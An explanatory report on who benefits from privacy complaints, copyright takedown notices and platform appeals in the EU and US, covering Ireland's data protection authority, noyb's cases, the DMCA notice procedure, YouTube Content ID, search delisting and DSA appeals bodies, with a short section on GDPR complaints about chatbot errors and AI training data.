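An order can do more good than a fine, though not always for the person who complained. Ireland's regulator decided six individual cross-border complaints in 2025. It found a breach in four, issued a reprimand each time and fined nobody. In one case, Microsoft had suspended a person's OneDrive account, then deleted their files after they asked for a copy. The regulator ordered Microsoft to explain more clearly when it deletes data and how users can appeal. That may help future users, but the complainant's files were already gone.

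Some results involve no formal decision. In September 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that a company was selling precise location data from people's phones. The Irish authority identified the company and got it to voluntarily suspend its use of Irish users' location data. The suspension may have protected more people than many fines do, but the fine rate doesn't include it.

The 1.3 per cent rate is misleading in the other direction too, because it doesn't only cover complaints. noyb also counted investigations that authorities had opened themselves, and some fines follow an organisation's own report. Two of the four organisations Ireland fined in 2025, a Dublin education board and the University of Limerick, had themselves reported the data breaches they were fined for. A person who complains may therefore have less than a 1.3 per cent chance of seeing a fine, but a better chance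 of getting an answer, a correction or a copy of their data.

The authorities reply that they use their powers whenever appropriate but don't have enough money or staff. Most of them told the EDPB so in 2023, and 57 per cent said they were not properly equipped for cross-border work. In the 2021 figures, the Dutch authority admitted that it had not handled all its closed complaints within a reasonable time or to a satisfactory standard. noyb answers that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62 per cent in four years without a significant rise in fines. Money is probably part of the explanation, but it can't explain why Slovakia fines so much more often than France.

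### Ireland and amicable settlements

Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so complaints about them go to the Data Protection Commission in Dublin. By the end of 2025, it had received 1,927 cross-border complaints as lead authority, two-thirds of them lodged in other countries. Its *One-Stop-Shop Cross-Border Complaints Statistics Report to September 2023* (2023) found that 87 per cent of such complaints concerned ten companies.

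A company with hundreds of millions of users will attract many complaints even if it behaves no worse than others. But the concentration of complaints means that a few companies deal with the same office year after year, as Galanter's repeat players do. Outside complaints, the Irish authority had 352 supervisory dealings with multinational technology companies in 2025, and the companies started 152 of them. The authority says that advising companies early prevents harm, and it may well do so. It also lets the companies learn what the authority will accept, which a person who complains once has little chance to do.

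Most of these complaints end in what Irish law calls an amicable resolution. Typically the company gives the complainant some or all of what she wanted, and the authority closes the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. The table combines the authority's own figures with those in Covington's *Irish DPC Reports on Cross-Border Activity and Resources* (2022) and *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report* (2025).

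| | End of 2021 | September 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border complaints concluded, as a share of all since 2018 | 65% | 79% | 82% | 79% |
| Amicable resolutions, as a share of concluded complaints | 86% | 83% | 79% (2024 only) | 78% (2025 only) |

Settlements have become slightly less common, but the backlog is growing again. Ireland received 315 valid cross-border complaints in 2025 and concluded 208.

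The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2023) objected that settling with repeat offenders, or over matters likely to affect many people, goes against the EDPB's own guidelines. *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta*, by the campaign group Ekō, makes a similar charge about a settlement that Ireland proposed to people who wanted to opt out of Meta's targeted advertising. ICCL (2023) also said that the other authorities routinely voted to make Ireland take tougher action. According to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023), this had happened to three-quarters of Ireland's decisions.

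Ireland has complained about such statistics for years. Critics once said it had failed to resolve 98 per cent of big technology cases, as ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reported. Data Protection Commission (2022) replied that public commentary rested on "information that is incomplete and lacking context", and published figures showing it had concluded nearly two-thirds of its cross-border complaints. The figures differed largely because the critics counted draft decisions, which can lead to a ruling, while Ireland counted closed files, most of which had ended in settlement. Ireland's case is also stronger because the other authorities agreed to its largest decision of 2025, a €530 million fine on TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China.

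A settlement can be the best result for someone who only wants a copy of her file. But when a complaint is about something the company does to everyone, such as targeted advertising, settling it leaves everyone else in the same position. Ireland's record therefore fits Galanter's account of how companies avoid unfavourable rules. It would fit better if companies were settling the strongest complaints and fighting the weak ones, but the published figures don't show how strong the complaints were.

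Complainants don't get any money from fines either, because it goes to the state. Ireland's data protection authority has issued €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, but a court must confirm each one before the authority can collect it, and large companies usually appeal. In 2025 it collected €125,000. In November 2025 the High Court also suspended an order that would have stopped TikTok's data transfers to China, until it hears the company's appeal.

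### What noyb has won

noyb files complaints in bulk and chooses them for the rules they might produce. It has lawyers, donors and years of experience, so its record is a good test of Epp's view that organised claimants can close the gap.

In August 2020, soon after the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States, noyb filed 101 complaints about websites that used tools from Google or Meta. noyb's *101 complaints overview* gives their status in August 2023.

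| Status after three years | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Pending | 73 |
| Won | 9 |
| Partly won | 3 |
| Lost | 1 |
| Authority stopped without a ruling | 10 |
| Withdrawn | 5 |

noyb won at least part of 12 of the 13 cases that ended in a ruling, a success rate of 92 per cent. Those 12 were also only 12 per cent of the complaints it had filed. When an authority stopped without a ruling, it was usually because the website had already dropped the tool. That helped the site's visitors, but gave other complainants no ruling to cite. All six complaints that had reached Ireland were still open.

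noyb has had much more effect through a few big cases. By its own count, €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in GDPR fines up to 2023 came from its cases. Most of that came from two cases against Meta, in which the EDPB overruled Ireland before Ireland imposed the fines. An individual would have struggled to keep such a case going through the Irish authority and then the EDPB.

Its complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp also led to a ruling that binds every lead authority. In 2022 the EDPB told Ireland's authority to open new investigations into how the three services used sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Ireland's authority sued, arguing that the EDPB had no power to order this. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the other authorities can make a lead authority widen its investigation, so a complainant whose lead authority investigates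 too narrowly may now get help from another country's authority.

Individual complainants occasionally establish rules too. Peter Nowak complained to the Irish authority in 2010 because an accountancy body wouldn't let him see his exam script. The Court of Justice ruled in his favour, and as a result exam candidates across the EU can ask for theirs. He then spent years arguing that the authority had ignored five other issues. He lost in three Irish courts, and in October 2025 the last of them ordered him to pay the authority's costs. noyb also had to contribute to the authority's costs when it dropped a case against it in January 2025, but it could absorb the loss and file the next complaint.

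Noyb's record supports Epp's view of how rules get made. It doesn't show that an organisation gets ordinary complaints decided faster or more favourably, because noyb chooses disputed questions that any authority would take a long time to decide.

### Whether an organisation may drive a complaint

In Austria and Belgium, a privacy group can complain only on behalf of someone who has authorised it, so a group that spots a breach must find a person whose data was involved.

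noyb did this on a large scale. From 2021 it used software to scan popular websites for cookie banners that seemed to break the law, and filed hundreds of complaints. One concerned VRT, a Flemish public broadcaster. The person who complained was a trainee at noyb, and noyb had picked the website. Austria, where noyb filed the complaint, sent it to Belgium as lead authority in 2023.

While that complaint was pending, a court ruling in another case gave Belgian companies a way to challenge complaints about their cookie banners without defending the banners themselves. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *European data protection authorities ask the Belgian DPA to investigate a complaint* (2026) reports that the authority ordered the publisher Mediahuis to change its cookie banners in 2024 after a complaint by noyb. Mediahuis appealed, and a Brussels court annulled the order in 2025 after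 finding that noyb had abused its right to complain. The authority then dismissed 16 other noyb complaints and proposed to dismiss the one about VRT.

Belgium argued that the law expects a person with a grievance to go to an organisation, whereas noyb had selected the targets, generated the complaints automatically and found people to sign them. Belgium also suspected that noyb was pursuing the aims of its board or donors. Austria objected that organisations like noyb exist to do this work. Evidence about a cookie banner also has to include screenshots and log files from the moment of the visit, so somebody must plan the visit in advance.

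The EDPB settled the dispute in May with Binding Decision 1/2026 (EDPB, 2026). Under EU case law, an authority that alleges abuse has to prove that the complaint defeated the purpose of the right, even if it formally followed the rules, and that the complainant intended to gain an improper advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it. The EDPB accepted that noyb had played the leading role. But the purpose of the right is to let people bring alleged breaches to an authority with professional help, and the complaint had done that. The EDPB found no concrete evidence that donors or board members had put their aims before the trainee's, and nobody had asked for money. It ordered Belgium to examine the complaint.

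The decision removes a defence that businesses had used successfully in Belgium. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald warns in *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026) that any activist body can now copy noyb's method and that authorities will find it very hard to dismiss the resulting complaints as abuse. The opposite result would have hurt representative bodies beyond this case, because they could have acted only for people who had already noticed a harm and come to them, and few people notice what a cookie banner does with their data.

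The EDPB's decision is narrower than the word "floodgates" suggests. The board relied on the evidence in this case and said that its decision doesn't prejudge other cases, even between the same parties. It also noted that nobody had sought compensation, which leaves open whether a business that collects complaints for profit would be treated differently. Nobody appealed against Belgium's 16 dismissals, and the decision doesn't cover them. Five years after the complaint, no authority had decided whether VRT's banner was lawful.

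### New rules for cross-border cases

A new EU regulation should make such delays rarer. The EDPB had urged lawmakers to prioritize it, and they adopted it in late 2025 as Regulation (EU) 2025/2518. It applies from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to send the other authorities a draft decision, or 12 in simpler cases, and can take up to 12 more months if the case is complex.

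The requirements for a valid complaint will be the same in every country, and complainants will be able to comment before an authority rejects their complaint. Companies will be able to see and answer the preliminary findings, as some authorities already allow, and will know roughly when a case should end.

The regulation also lets authorities close a complaint early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant doesn't object in time. People who only wanted their data or a correction should get it sooner. But while noyb will know whether to object, a first-time complainant may not realise that saying nothing ends the case. If Galanter is right, early closure will suit companies and experienced complainants better than everyone else.

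### Complaints about AI chatbots

In 2025 a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot produced a false account in which he had been sentenced to 21 years for murdering two of his sons and trying to kill the third. With noyb's help, he filed a complaint against OpenAI, arguing that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

He was unusually well placed to notice the harm because he had looked himself up. If an employer had asked the same question and quietly rejected him, he would not have known there was anything to complain about. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, the group filed an earlier complaint in April 2024 for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the data.

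The first argument in Holmen's case was about which authority should decide it. OpenAI has had an office in Dublin since September 2023, which could make Ireland the lead authority. noyb (2025) told the authority that received the complaint that this was "probably just a pro forma office" in a shared building, and that the office did not control the language model. If a company has no real base in the EU, the one-stop shop doesn't apply and each national authority can act against it directly. A company therefore gains an advantage by choosing its regulator, even before anyone examines the complaint.

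Holmen got part of what he wanted, but not from a regulator. Dawn (2025) reported at the time of the complaint that ChatGPT had begun searching the internet for its answers and no longer called him a murderer. noyb said the false information was still in the system. No decision on either complaint appears to be public.

Ireland has also opened an AI investigation of its own, into whether X lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models. The investigation began in April 2025 and was still gathering information at the end of 2025. It could protect every European who has posted on X, including those who don't know that their posts were used to train a model.

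By contrast, a complaint to Ireland's data protection authority about another company's AI training ended in an amicable resolution (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The company gave the complainant the personal data requested and said it had not found the person's verified email address in its training data. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from the account. The authority asked the complainant to reply by a set date if dissatisfied, received no reply, and treated the complaint as resolved.

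This was a gain for one person, and a complainant without a lawyer could hardly have obtained the promise alone. But a search for an email address would miss a passage that gave only the person's name, and the complainant could not check the company's answer. Other people whose data the company may have used got nothing from the case, because the authority never had to decide whether the training was lawful.

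## Who sends copyright and search removal requests

A privacy complaint goes to a public authority, which may take years to decide it. Someone who finds her photograph on a stranger's website can instead ask the company that hosts the site to remove it, and the company often does so within days, without any official seeing the request. Companies have handled billions of these requests, so there is much better evidence about who sends them than about who files privacy complaints.

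### The American notice procedure

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, added in 1998 by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), protects a platform from damages for its users' copying if the platform follows a set procedure.

1. **Notice.** The copyright owner, or an agent, tells the platform which work someone has copied and where the copy is. She states that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. She swears under penalty of perjury only that she may act for the owner, not that the copying is illegal.
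2. **Removal.** The platform promptly takes the item down and tells the user who posted it.
3. **Counter-notice.** The user can reply, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. He has to give his name and address and accept that the sender may sue him in a federal court.
4. **Restoration.** The platform forwards the reply to the sender. If she doesn't sue, the platform puts the item back between ten and fourteen business days after it received the counter-notice.

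Search engines follow a shorter version. They remove the link, but they have no duty to tell the owner of the page.

### Why platforms remove first

A platform may receive a notice that is probably wrong against a video that earns it $2 a year in advertising. If it leaves the video up and the notice turns out to be right, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work copied. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of that award costs $15 on average, so removing the video is cheaper. The user could in theory sue over a wrongful removal, but in most cases the terms of service protect the platform from such suits. The sender also faces little risk, because he owes damages only if he knowingly misrepresented something important, and only for losses the victim can prove.

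For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) interviewed or surveyed nearly three dozen companies that receive or send notices. Most of the platforms said they removed items even when unsure about the claim, and four removed everything senders asked them to. One platform that employs reviewers for borderline cases described each refusal as "betting the company". Platforms with few notices and loyal users pushed back more. One small team sometimes asks a sender to withdraw a doubtful notice, but removes the item if the sender refuses.

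Experiments support this. In a 2004 experiment listed by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), a Dutch campaign group posted a famous nineteenth-century essay through ten internet providers, then sent each a false copyright notice. Seven removed the essay, although its copyright had expired long before.

Platforms have less incentive to comply with doubtful notices when courts narrow companies' liability for their users' copying, because refusing then carries less risk. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Fire Back at Cox in $1B Supreme Court Piracy Case* (2025) describes *Cox v. Sony*, a case about internet providers' liability that reached the Supreme Court in 2025.

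The interviews are also relevant to competition. Most platforms received few notices and had staff read them. A few received millions, processed them with software, and often did more than the law requires, such as filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove items themselves. Smaller platforms feared that courts and copyright owners would expect the same of them, which they could not afford. This is the fixed-cost argument again, but the evidence here is companies' fears, not changes in their market share.

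### Mistakes by large and small senders

Urban and colleagues then drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from the 108 million that companies, almost always Google, had passed to Lumen, a public archive of removal notices, between May and October 2013. The researchers and law students compared the work in each request with the page it targeted by hand. Nearly all the sampled requests concerned Google's web search, and 92 per cent came from copyright owners' agents, mostly trade associations and specialist enforcement firms.

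A second random sample contained 1,732 requests, all to Google's image search. The senders were mostly individuals and small businesses, such as photographers and a maker of greeting cards. One woman in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent 53 per cent of the sample. She was trying to hide forum posts that she considered defamatory or threatening, but copyright law doesn't cover defamation or threats. The table therefore shows the image requests with and without hers.

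| | Web search | Image search without Miller | Image search, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable requests | 28.4% | 36.8% | 70.2% |
| Work or copy not properly identified | 15.4% | 2.9% | – |
| Possible fair use (copying that the law allows) | 7.3% | 11.6% | – |
| Complaint not about copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% | 60% |
| Doubt about who owned the work | – | 6.1% | – |
| Request aimed at a social media site | 0.5% | 24.6% | – |

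Most of the mistakes large senders made were typical of software. The British record industry's association, protecting songs by Usher, asked Google to remove a film called *The House of Usher*. An enforcement firm working for HBO, which makes *Girls*, reported an episode of *New Girl*. Another firm sent more than 57,000 requests against file-sharing sites that had closed long before.

Small senders misunderstood the law more often. Many wanted a picture of themselves taken down for privacy reasons, but the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer.

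The weaker senders were wrong more often, and their individual mistakes did more damage. About two-thirds of the web requests targeted torrent and file-search sites, where little lawful speech is at stake, while the image requests often targeted blogs and personal pages. But large senders made far more mistakes in total. A 28.4 per cent rate across 108 million requests means about 30 million questionable ones, more than a thousand times as many as in the whole set of image requests.

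Platforms treat the two groups differently. Several told Urban and colleagues that a human always reviews notices from small or first-time senders. Google has a programme for trusted senders, whose members sent 95 per cent of the web requests. Galanter's clerk in the small claims court trusted the big creditors similarly. The extra scrutiny of newcomers is reasonable, given their error rate, but the trust in programme members is harder to defend. Daniel Seng, a legal scholar whose figures Urban and colleagues cite, found that Google accepted 96.2 per cent of requests from trusted senders, slightly less than the 97.5 per cent Google reported for all senders.

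### Criticism of the study

The best-known objection is that the data came almost entirely from Google. Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, point out that a search engine doesn't host the material, so the sample can't support conclusions about sites where users post material, such as YouTube and Facebook. They also argue that remixes and cover versions are not automatically fair use, and that a sender who reports one isn't acting in bad faith just because the user might have a defence. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* goes further and argues that the estimate of possible fair use is flawed because remixes need the owner's permission and covers need a licence. It adds that Google helped fund the research, and that the researchers didn't interview small senders or anyone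 whose material had been removed.

Urban and colleagues had conceded the first point in the report, writing that the results "cannot be extrapolated to the entire world of notice sending". They said that their interviews with other kinds of platform partly filled the gap, and that neither funder influenced the work or saw it before publication. They also argued that their figures were too low, because Google had withheld some of the notices it rejected and they had assumed that a request was valid if the page had since vanished, as it had in 26 per cent of the web cases. They replied to their critics at greater length in 2017. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society found the reply very persuasive, though the person who wrote that assessment used to work on removals at Google. The peer-reviewed version, *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), put the share of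 questionable web requests slightly higher, at 31 per cent.

The critics are right that the fair use figure is uncertain. The most reliable figure is that 4.2 per cent of web requests, about 4.5 million in six months, targeted a page that plainly had nothing to do with the copyrighted work. Both critics cite Google's high acceptance rate against the study, but that rate doesn't show that the notices were valid, because platforms have good reason to accept invalid ones.

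One Swedish sender made up 53 per cent of the sample, which roughly matches her actual share of the requests, so her weight is not a flaw in the sample. She sent nearly a million requests in six months across all the Google services in the archive. That volume makes her a repeat player, but not in Galanter's sense, because she had a great deal at stake and was not trying to shape the rules.

### Why few people send counter-notices

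Only one of the companies that Urban and colleagues questioned received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many received none, including some large services that handled thousands of notices. One copyright owner who had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years got seven replies. Two concerned clerical errors the owner had made, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites whose operators knew the owner would never sue them there.

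The law partly explains why few users contest removals. Almost all the requests in the archive went to web search, where nobody has to tell a page's owner that a link was removed. Users who do find out must give the sender their address to contest the removal, and one platform described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed notices to find out where their former wives lived. Users also risk a lawsuit with damages of up to $150,000, usually without knowing whether they would win. Even if they are right, their material stays down for at least ten business days, which can be too long for a campaign video or a shop's holiday sale.

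Madigan and Hartline, by contrast, argue that the procedure favours users, because a pirate only has to fill in a form, while the owner must then start an expensive federal lawsuit or let the copying go on. Both sides can be right, since the threat of a lawsuit frightens honest users but not foreign pirates.

Surveys of users partly make up for the missing interviews. Jon Penney asked nearly 1,300 people what they would do about a removal they believed was wrong. Only 34 per cent said they would challenge it, and women were less willing to do so than men. A French government survey found that people whose uploads a platform had actually blocked were more likely to contest the decision. The results for every 1,000 French internet users are as follows.

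| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Shared someone else's audio or video | 330 |
| Had an upload blocked | 43 |
| Challenged the last block | 25 |
| Won | 14 |

More than half of the blocked users objected, far more than one would expect from the American counter-notice figures, probably because a platform's own objection form is easier and less frightening than a legal document that could lead to a lawsuit. People seem willing to object when it is easy and carries little risk, and many of them are right.

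### Who sends most requests now

Google's web search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, sent 3.2 billion of them. The next largest senders were Rivendell, with about 420 million, and the enforcement arm of the company that owns Pornhub, with 390 million. These three senders account for roughly four-fifths of the total.

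Google removed 54 per cent of the reported links. Another 35 per cent were not yet in its index, and it blocked those in advance. It had already dealt with 8 per cent and took no action on 3 per cent. Link-Busters has a good record for accuracy because it focuses on pirate libraries, so its dominance is not in itself a sign of abuse.

YouTube has a separate system, Content ID, which compares every upload with files that copyright owners have supplied. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video or take its advertising income. Van der Sar (2026) reports in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* that the system made 2.5 billion claims that year. TorrentFreak calculated that Content ID's 4,828 members were responsible for over 99 per cent of all copyright actions on YouTube in the first half of 2023, an average of more than 200,000 each. The more than 300,000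 other rights holders averaged 37.

Uploaders rarely dispute copyright claims on YouTube. In 2024 they disputed 0.54 per cent of automated claims and 1.13 per cent of manual claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders won over 65 per cent of the disputes. At the automated rate, 2.2 billion claims would lead to about 12 million disputes, of which uploaders would win nearly 8 million.

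That win rate is high partly because YouTube counts a claimant's silence as a win for the uploader. A dispute goes first to the claimant, who has 30 days to drop the claim or insist on it. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* questions whether an uploader who has waited a month has really won. It also reports that uploaders filed 3.7 million disputes in the first half of 2021, and claimants stood by about 1.5 million of those claims. Only 38,864 cases reached the point where a second objection from the uploader drew a formal removal notice. In most of the others, either the uploader or the claimant gave up. If an uploader sends a counter-notice after a removal notice, the copyright owner sues in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

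A few organised senders dominate, as Galanter would have expected, but one-shotters win most of the disputes they start, which he would not have expected. Edelman's account fits YouTube better, because a private procedure has largely replaced the legal one, and whoever made a claim is the first to judge an objection to it. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, adds that users have little influence over the rules because they lack the time and money to lobby YouTube and can't easily leave.

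### What small creators can get

Anyone can send YouTube a removal notice through a free web form, and over 2.5 million channels also have a tool that finds copies of their videos. But YouTube reserves Content ID for companies that can show they need it and have the staff to run it. If 500 videos use a record label's song, Content ID lets the label automatically collect the advertising income from all of them. A musician without Content ID has to report the videos one at a time and can only have them removed. This difference is large, because owners chose the income over removal in more than 90 per cent of Content ID claims in 2024.

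YouTube limits access to some removal tools because of the risk of abuse and error. Google's *Transparency Report* states that the rate of attempted abuse is ten times higher on the open web form than in the limited-access tools. A wrong claim in an automated system could also take income from thousands of people at once.

Some small copyright owners never reach the form for sending a notice. A representative of independent record labels told a US Copyright Office hearing in 2016 that a search for how to send one had turned up mostly legal documents and no simple button, according to a filing from Columbia University's Kernochan Center. Tushnet, a law professor who spoke for a non-profit site of fan-made works, told a Senate committee that the site got less than one notice a month and that most were invalid. Volunteer lawyers explained the mistake to each sender, which few platforms can afford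 to do.

### Search delisting in Europe and reputation firms

Europeans have another way to remove a search result. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to stop showing a page in results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. The page itself stays online. The search engine weighs the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information, and people whose requests it refuses can complain to a privacy authority. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society cites reports that relatively few people do, and that the authorities often agree with Google.

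*Three Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2018), by Google's own researchers, covers the first three years of delisting requests. The thousand most frequent requesters, about 0.25 per cent of the total, made about 15 per cent of the requests. Many of them were law firms and reputation-management services acting for individuals. On average, each made about 70 times as many requests as a requester outside the group. Individuals and occasional users still made the great majority of requests, so delisting is much less concentrated than copyright removal. A person needs only one successful request to hide an old story about herself, while a publisher has to keep requesting the removal of new copies.

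Reputation firms have also used copyright notices, which are easier to misuse than delisting requests because the search engine considers only who owns the text, not whether the public has an interest in the story. To misuse one, a firm pastes a news article into a blog, gives the copy an earlier date and reports the original as stolen.

The Spanish firm Eliminalia, among other methods, sent search engines false copyright complaints about articles its clients disliked. In February 2023 Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, and its partner newspapers published findings from nearly 50,000 of the firm's leaked files. It had worked for some 1,500 clients, including convicted criminals. They benefited from the firm's experience in filing complaints, at the expense of journalists and their readers.

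Misuse by one requester can distort the data for a whole country. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied copyright requests to Google about Israeli websites and found that 66 per cent concerned damage to someone's reputation, most of them sent by a single requester. At least 88 per cent of the genuine copyright requests identified clear infringements.

### Removal requests aimed at AI

The copyright takedown procedure works best for AI-made pictures, songs and videos that someone has uploaded, because each has an address and a host. The sender must still own rights to something in the item. An illustrator may have a claim against an AI picture that closely copies her drawing, but a singer usually has none against a song that imitates her voice, because American copyright protects recordings and not voices. Like Ella Miller, the singer has a real grievance that a copyright notice does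 not cover. The Take It Down Act fills this gap only for intimate images. YouTube has accepted privacy requests about AI imitations of a person's face or voice since 2024. In October 2025 it began offering members of its partner programme a tool that looks for their faces in other people's videos, so established creators got the automated tool first, as they did with Content ID.

It is harder to get works removed from training data. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got a website to take down Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used to train language models. The group could do this because it knew which of its members' titles were in the collection, which a single novelist might never have found out. But the removal did not affect models already trained on the books.

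Section 512's takedown procedure fits chatbot answers worst of all, because the sender must point to a particular item and an answer doesn't exist until someone asks the question. The section also protects companies from liability for what users store or what search engines link to, so it may not cover text that a company's own model writes. Developers can instead block a topic or a name. In December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it came to certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had been to prison. The block kept the chatbot from repeating the claim, but also from answering questions about anyone else called Brian Hood.

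## Who gains from appeals against platform decisions

On YouTube, an uploader who disputes a copyright claim has to persuade the claimant first. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a more neutral reviewer for most other disputes about what a platform removes or leaves up. In December 2025, a Czech photographer asked one of these reviewers, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, to review a photo that Facebook had removed. It showed a nude person with both nipples blurred, in line with Facebook's rules. The Centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta, which owns Facebook, restored the photo in March 2026. Few users reach one of these reviewers, and most of those who do get a less useful answer.

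### Two levels of appeal

A user first appeals to the platform itself. She can contest its decision to remove her post, suspend her account or reject her report of illegal content. The platform has to respond promptly and must not decide the appeal by software alone.

A user who is still unhappy with a platform's decision can take the dispute to any certified outside body that covers the platform and works in a suitable language. National regulators have certified nine. A body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in difficult cases. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. The user can also go to court, but in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (Jahangir, 2025), the researcher Paddy Leerssen says a deleted post is rarely worth the cost of a lawsuit.

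Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves in the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission credits the DSA with these reversals, although several large platforms handled appeals before the law existed and would have reversed some decisions anyway.

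The average hides big differences between companies. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the figures from the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025.

| Service | Appeals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not published |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90% |
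| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 94% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67% |

Shopping sites reverse their decisions on appeal most often, possibly because a seller can resolve doubts about a product by sending a document. YouTube reverses its decisions less often than TikTok, either because it makes fewer mistakes or because it is less willing to admit them, and the figures can't show which.

Appealing also carries a risk, because platforms may suspend people who keep filing plainly unfounded appeals. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the same six months, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Platforms suspended only 438 users for unfounded reports about other people's posts. Some of the 1.65 million were presumably spammers, but no outsider has checked how many had a fair complaint.

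### The decisions nobody contests

The Commission's announcement doesn't give the total number of decisions that platforms made, but a figure from Meta allows a rough estimate of the share that was contested. Around 2022, Meta told its Oversight Board, a panel that reviews its moderation decisions, that it was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions on content every day worldwide. If one in ten concerned a user in the EU, that would be about 1.8 billion in half a year, and the 15.3 million appeals would be a little under 1 per cent of them. The real share could easily be double or half that.

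The success rate of appeals does not show how many people lost posts unfairly and never appealed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, ten of the owners appeal and three win. If the other 990 removals were wrong equally often, 297 more people lost a post unfairly. The number may be much lower if only people who are sure of their case appeal, or higher if many people assume that appealing is pointless.

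A random check of uncontested decisions by someone outside the company would settle the matter. Without one, officials tend to use the reversals as proof that the law works. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reports that a Commission spokesperson answered American accusations of censorship by pointing out that TikTok and Meta had reversed 35 per cent of 16 million contested removals in the second half of 2024. Those 5.6 million reversals helped users, but they also mean that the two companies made at least 5.6 million decisions they couldn't defend, and the companies themselves decided which ones to count. This fits the pattern Edelman describes, in which companies run a procedure and officials accept it as evidence of compliance.

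### People who want a post taken down

People whose reports a platform has rejected have the same right to appeal, but they seem to do worse. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing abuse online, tested the system between April 2024 and July 2025 by reporting 301 posts on five platforms. Qualified lawyers had judged each post very likely to be illegal. Platforms removed 44 per cent after a simple report in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025, according to HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025).

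HateAid then filed 134 appeals with the platforms. The success rate fell from 24 per cent in 2024 to 7.2 per cent in 2025. Instagram upheld a third of HateAid's appeals in 2024 but none in 2025, after Meta loosened its rules on political and religious speech. HateAid objects that a change in company rules shouldn't affect posts that break the law. YouTube offered no way to appeal a decision about a reported comment.

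The speed of some decisions also raised doubts about whether people were making them. In 2024 TikTok answered 76 per cent of HateAid's appeals in exactly 30 minutes, and X answered 88 per cent of its appeals in under an hour. X says that people oversee every review. HateAid suspects that software made the decisions, but it can't see how the companies handle appeals internally. The DSA doesn't allow software to decide an appeal alone.

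These figures come from a campaign group's small, self-selected sample, so they don't show how often platforms fail in general. They probably overstate how well the system works for ordinary users, who have no lawyers to vet their reports. Reporting illegal content is also harder than reporting a breach of the platform's rules. On Facebook, reporting a threat took five clicks under the company's rules and at least 15 under the law, and some of the DSA's duties apply only to legal reports.

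### How the Appeals Centre's wins add up

Appeals Centre Europe covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It judges whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account, but doesn't decide whether a post is illegal. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* is the fullest account so far of what happens at appeals bodies outside the platforms.

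The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes that year. About 12,400 were eligible. The rest were about matters it doesn't handle, such as hacked accounts, or contained too little information. For each eligible dispute, the Centre asked the platform for the post. If nothing arrived within 30 days, it could make a "default decision" in the user's favour without seeing the post.

By the end of March 2026, the appeals body had made 10,285 decisions. It overturned the platform after a review in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378 were default decisions, so users' success rate depends on whether those are counted.

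| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User wins when the Centre reviewed the content | 1,714 of 2,907 | 59% |
| User wins of any kind, including defaults | 9,092 of 10,285 | 88% |
| Eligible disputes that led to a win after review | 1,714 of 12,400 | 14% |
| All disputes submitted that led to a win after review | 1,714 of 24,000 | 7% |

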